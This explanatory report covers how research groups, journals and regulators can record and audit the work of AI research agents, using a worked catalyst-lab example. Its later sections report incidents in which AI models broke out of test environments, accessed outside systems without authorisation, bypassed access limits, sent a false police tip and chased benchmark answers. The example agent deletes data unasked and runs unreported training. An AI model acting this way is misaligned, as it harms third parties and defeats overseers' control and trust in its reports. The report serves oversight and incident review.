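| Statement of AI use | An agent running a named model cleaned the data, trained the models and drafted the text | The nine deletions and the two unreported training runs |
| Decision record | Who proposed the deletions, who ruled on them and why | Any choice that nobody noticed was a choice |
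| Reporting checklist | How many models the agent trained, how it picked one, where people intervened | The reasons for particular decisions |
| Full log | Everything the harness saved | The important steps, among thousands of trivial ones |

A good statement of AI use is specific. The computer scientist William Kretschmer begins *On AI Disclosures* (2026) by listing the tasks given to GPT-5.6 Sol, including finding legal precedents and recalling words, and adds that a human did all the writing. Kretschmer wants mathematics journals and conferences to require this sort of detail.

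Even a specific statement about AI use gives readers little information about how the work was done or whether the rest of it is open. In UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking*, a review of 547 environmental-science papers found that they routinely name the model but almost never record which methods it suggested, or which suggestions the researchers accepted, revised or rejected. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that preprints disclosing AI use were not reliably more likely to share code or data, even when the disclosure named the tool and its purpose.

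A decision record is meant to fill this gap. In the PLOS Biology perspective *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work. The timing matters because someone who reconstructs the reasons afterwards already knows which result they have to justify.

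One materials-science project already keeps a similar record. *ORCHID-SAGE* (2026) describes an assessment of the chromium–nickel system in which agents carried out most steps, from literature search to optimisation, while a human expert selected phases, accepted new records and made new rules where a result exposed a gap. The log gives the date, person responsible, justification and any source for each decision. It also labels the agents' own decisions, so a reader can see which ones no person made. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) would also have the log record what the person inspected or recalculated, and who assumed responsibility for the result.

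With those fields, an invented record for the nine deletions might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should nine of the 200 catalysts be left out of the training data? |
| Proposed by | The agent, in step 9, 3 November 2026, 14:02; nobody had asked it to |
| Recorded reason | "Nine activity values look like measurement errors" (model's output; actual cause untested) |
| Alternatives | Keep all 200; drop only rows whose repeat measurements disagree |
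| Checked | Repeat measurements for all nine: seven disagree, two agree |
| Decision | Revised: leave out seven, restore two, retrain all four models on 193 rows |
| Decided by | The chemist in charge, 4 November 2026, 10:15 |
| Consequence | Approval of the 12 syntheses withheld until the new ranking is ready |
| Evidence | Trace entries for step 9; hashes of both spreadsheets; notebook pages |

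The record takes a few minutes to write, and most projects would need perhaps five or ten. It also shows that the chemist decided a day after the agent had acted, which a statement like "the authors reviewed all AI output" would conceal. But people can only record decisions they notice, so the agent's two extra training runs would never get an entry unless the chemist found them in the trace.

A checklist helps here because every project has to answer the same questions. The checklist by Ding and colleagues, whose survey of 24 systems supplied the disclosure rates at the start, links each item to a way research goes wrong and to the minimum evidence required. For selected results, authors must report the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them, which would have exposed the extra runs. Three further items are proposals that the survey didn't measure: where each baseline came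 from and how much tuning it received, whether the evaluator is separate from the system that made the claim, and a timestamped registration of the hypotheses.

Publishing the full log leaves the least room for selective reporting. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a log that adds to an ordinary trace plans committed before the experiments that use them, a label on each exploratory claim, and a single command that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model. A reviewer with an hour to spare would probably get more from that command than from the rest of the log.

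The case against requiring full logs is mostly about the work involved and its side effects. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use of a chatbot on one paper can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. Finding them, removing private material and anonymising the rest for peer review may take many hours, and some otherwise honest researchers would find it easier to declare no AI use at all. If a harness keeps the logs automatically, researchers don't have to collect the material, but they still have to redact it.

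Authors can decline to disclose under any of these rules, so easy disclosure has an advantage that comparing the rules' contents doesn't show: authors are more likely to do it. The catalyst group should publish a specific statement, its decision records and the checklist, and keep the full log, with a hash held outside the group, so that an editor can ask for it later. Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a permanent identifier, like a serial number, so that people can connect similar errors across papers, though an agent that changes with every update may not remain the same agent.

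### Journal, conference and funder rules

Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals to ask authors at submission whether they used AI. More recent norms explicitly cover agents. *AI and authorship*, from September 2026, requires authors to disclose their use of "analytic agents" and code generators as well as chatbots. They must give the tool, version, provider, dates of use and tasks, normally in the methods section. Human authors remain solely accountable and must verify the data, code and statistical claims. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, written for the publisher JMIR, Leung (2026) similarly advises authors to treat an AI tool like any other research instrument.

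Some editors reject a general rule that authors disclose AI use. Turner (2026) reports in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* that the Journal of the American College of Cardiology doesn't require disclosure, on the grounds that authors are responsible for what they publish however they produced it. Turner adds that nobody can enforce such rules, since a detector can't reconstruct how an author worked, and that honest authors attract suspicion while dishonest ones don't disclose. These are good arguments about help with writing, but they have little bearing on the catalyst case, because the same journal still expects authors to describe AI they used to conduct the research.

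Conference policies vary more. The International Conference on Learning Representations required authors to disclose any use of language models in submissions for 2026 and warned that it could reject papers that broke the rule. Agents4Science, an experimental conference in 2025, asked for papers with an AI system as first author, the opposite of most journals' policy.

Funders have concentrated on grant applications. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas, and limited each investigator to six applications a year. These rules do little to settle how a funded group should supervise an agent. The European Commission comes closer in its guidelines on generative AI in research, but these are not binding. It asks researchers to report the tools they used substantially and to remain responsible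 for the output.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on logs and human oversight, but few research agents fall under them. The rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, university admissions and credit scoring. Searching for catalysts isn't on the list, but an agent that a university used to rank applicants for a doctoral programme would be high-risk.

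Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. Other articles require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't generally require the logs to include prompts or code versions, or to be stored in a tamper-evident way, so a reviewer could be unable to trace a number in a paper even if the system complied.

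Article 14 requires the system's design to let the person in charge understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 then requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is the closest the law comes to answering Elish's concern. A hospital that assigned oversight to an overworked technician with no authority to refuse would itself be in breach.

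Two exemptions concern research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that the catalyst group built only for its own research would qualify. A general programming agent that the group bought would not, because its developer sells it for all sorts of work, but using it to study catalysts still wouldn't make it high-risk.

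Article 2(8) exempts research on AI systems themselves before anyone sells them or puts them into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A team could develop a diagnostic agent on stored scans under this exemption, but would lose the exemption when it started a trial with patients in a hospital.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

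### Regulated laboratories

Drug companies have faced stricter record-keeping rules for decades. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs electronic records that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require, such as records of a drug's manufacture or safety testing. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and inspectors must be able to review and copy the trail. Under guidance dating from 2003, the FDA enforces Part 11's audit-trail provision flexibly, but the underlying rules on drug records still apply.

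Part 11's rules on signatures are useful outside the drug industry. Each electronic signature belongs to one person, and nobody else may use it. The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The company also needs written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their signatures.

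An agent therefore can't sign. If it works under the chemist's login, the audit trail will wrongly attribute its actions to the chemist, even if every entry is intact. The catalyst group isn't subject to Part 11, but it could copy the rule that a signed record must state what the signature means. Otherwise, "approved" on the synthesis form could mean that the chemist checked the data or only that the robot is available.

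The European counterpart is Annex 11 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the 2011 version, companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, keeping an audit trail of all relevant changes and deletions, with a reason for each. They should also review the trail regularly, whereas most of the proposals for agent logs leave regular review to the reader's discretion.

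In July 2025, the European Commission published for comment a much longer draft of Annex 11 and a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI. The draft Annex 22 covers models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It says companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical manufacturing applications. In less critical ones, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the output is fit for purpose. Under these rules, an agent could draft a training document but could not decide whether to release a batch of medicine. Companies should check whether a final text has been published before designing a system around the draft.

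### Logs that nobody read

Incidents at AI companies in 2026 show why regular review is needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

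Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The record of that incident was about seven months old, so a policy of deleting logs after the EU Act's six-month minimum could already have erased it.

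Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. At one minute each, a person would need about 75 working years to read the flagged transcripts, so there was no realistic alternative to using a model. But this meant that a Claude model judged the conduct of other Claude models, and the finding that nothing else was as severe depends on how good it is at that.

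In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases, which it described as much less severe. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

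One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip through it in July, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

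The Australian government waited longer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Medicare data in June and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". The dates don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which would call for better monitoring, and how much came after, which would call for a deadline for telling the people affected.

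Legal deadlines mostly address the second problem. Once the high-risk rules apply, the EU AI Act will give providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. EU data-protection law already gives organisations 72 hours from awareness to report most breaches of personal data. Neither deadline starts to run while the evidence is in a log that nobody has opened, so a company that monitors carefully takes on reporting duties that a careless one can postpone.

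Software that reads the log during the run can shorten the first delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The catalyst group can do a simple version of this. Its harness could stop the run and message the chemist if the agent contacts an address that isn't on an approved list. For everything else, a named person should review a short list of unusual events on a fixed schedule. An incident would go unreviewed for three or four days on average with a weekly check, and about six weeks with a quarterly one. The group should also decide in advance who will phone the partner company if the agent leaks that company's data, because that is hard to settle during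 an incident.

### Who should see the records after an incident

METR argues that outsiders should lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The proposal followed an incident in July 2026, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

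METR wants an investigation to establish what the models did, whether they deceived anyone, and whether something in their training caused it. Transcripts alone can't settle the last question, so investigators would also need to run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower early investigations that give the public the basic facts.

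Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. Transcripts can contain personal data, trade secrets or working attack methods. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it notified every agency concerned and briefed the White House.

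These are mostly reasons to limit publication, and they're much weaker as reasons to refuse an investigator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The company also has an interest in a mild verdict, so it shouldn't be the only one to decide which records are relevant. Anthropic found the January incident while preparing records for an outsider, before the outsider had read anything. Too little access can also bias the result. Ding and colleagues cite an argument that restricted access makes evaluators miss more problems, and a scheme that grades access by what evaluators may run, what they may know and how long they have. An investigator's report should state what the company refused to provide, so that readers can judge how far to trust a finding of no problems.

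A research group can decide before an incident who will get which records. If something goes wrong with the catalyst agent, the university's integrity officer should get the whole audit trail, the partner company everything that concerns its data, and a journal the records behind the disputed claim. The public needs an account of what happened and what the group corrected, which can usually leave out names and passwords.

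However, the group can't hand over the model or its training data, because they belong to the provider. The provider may also have the only copy of the raw reasoning. If the group wants an investigator to be able to run the same model a year later, it has to ask for that in the contract.
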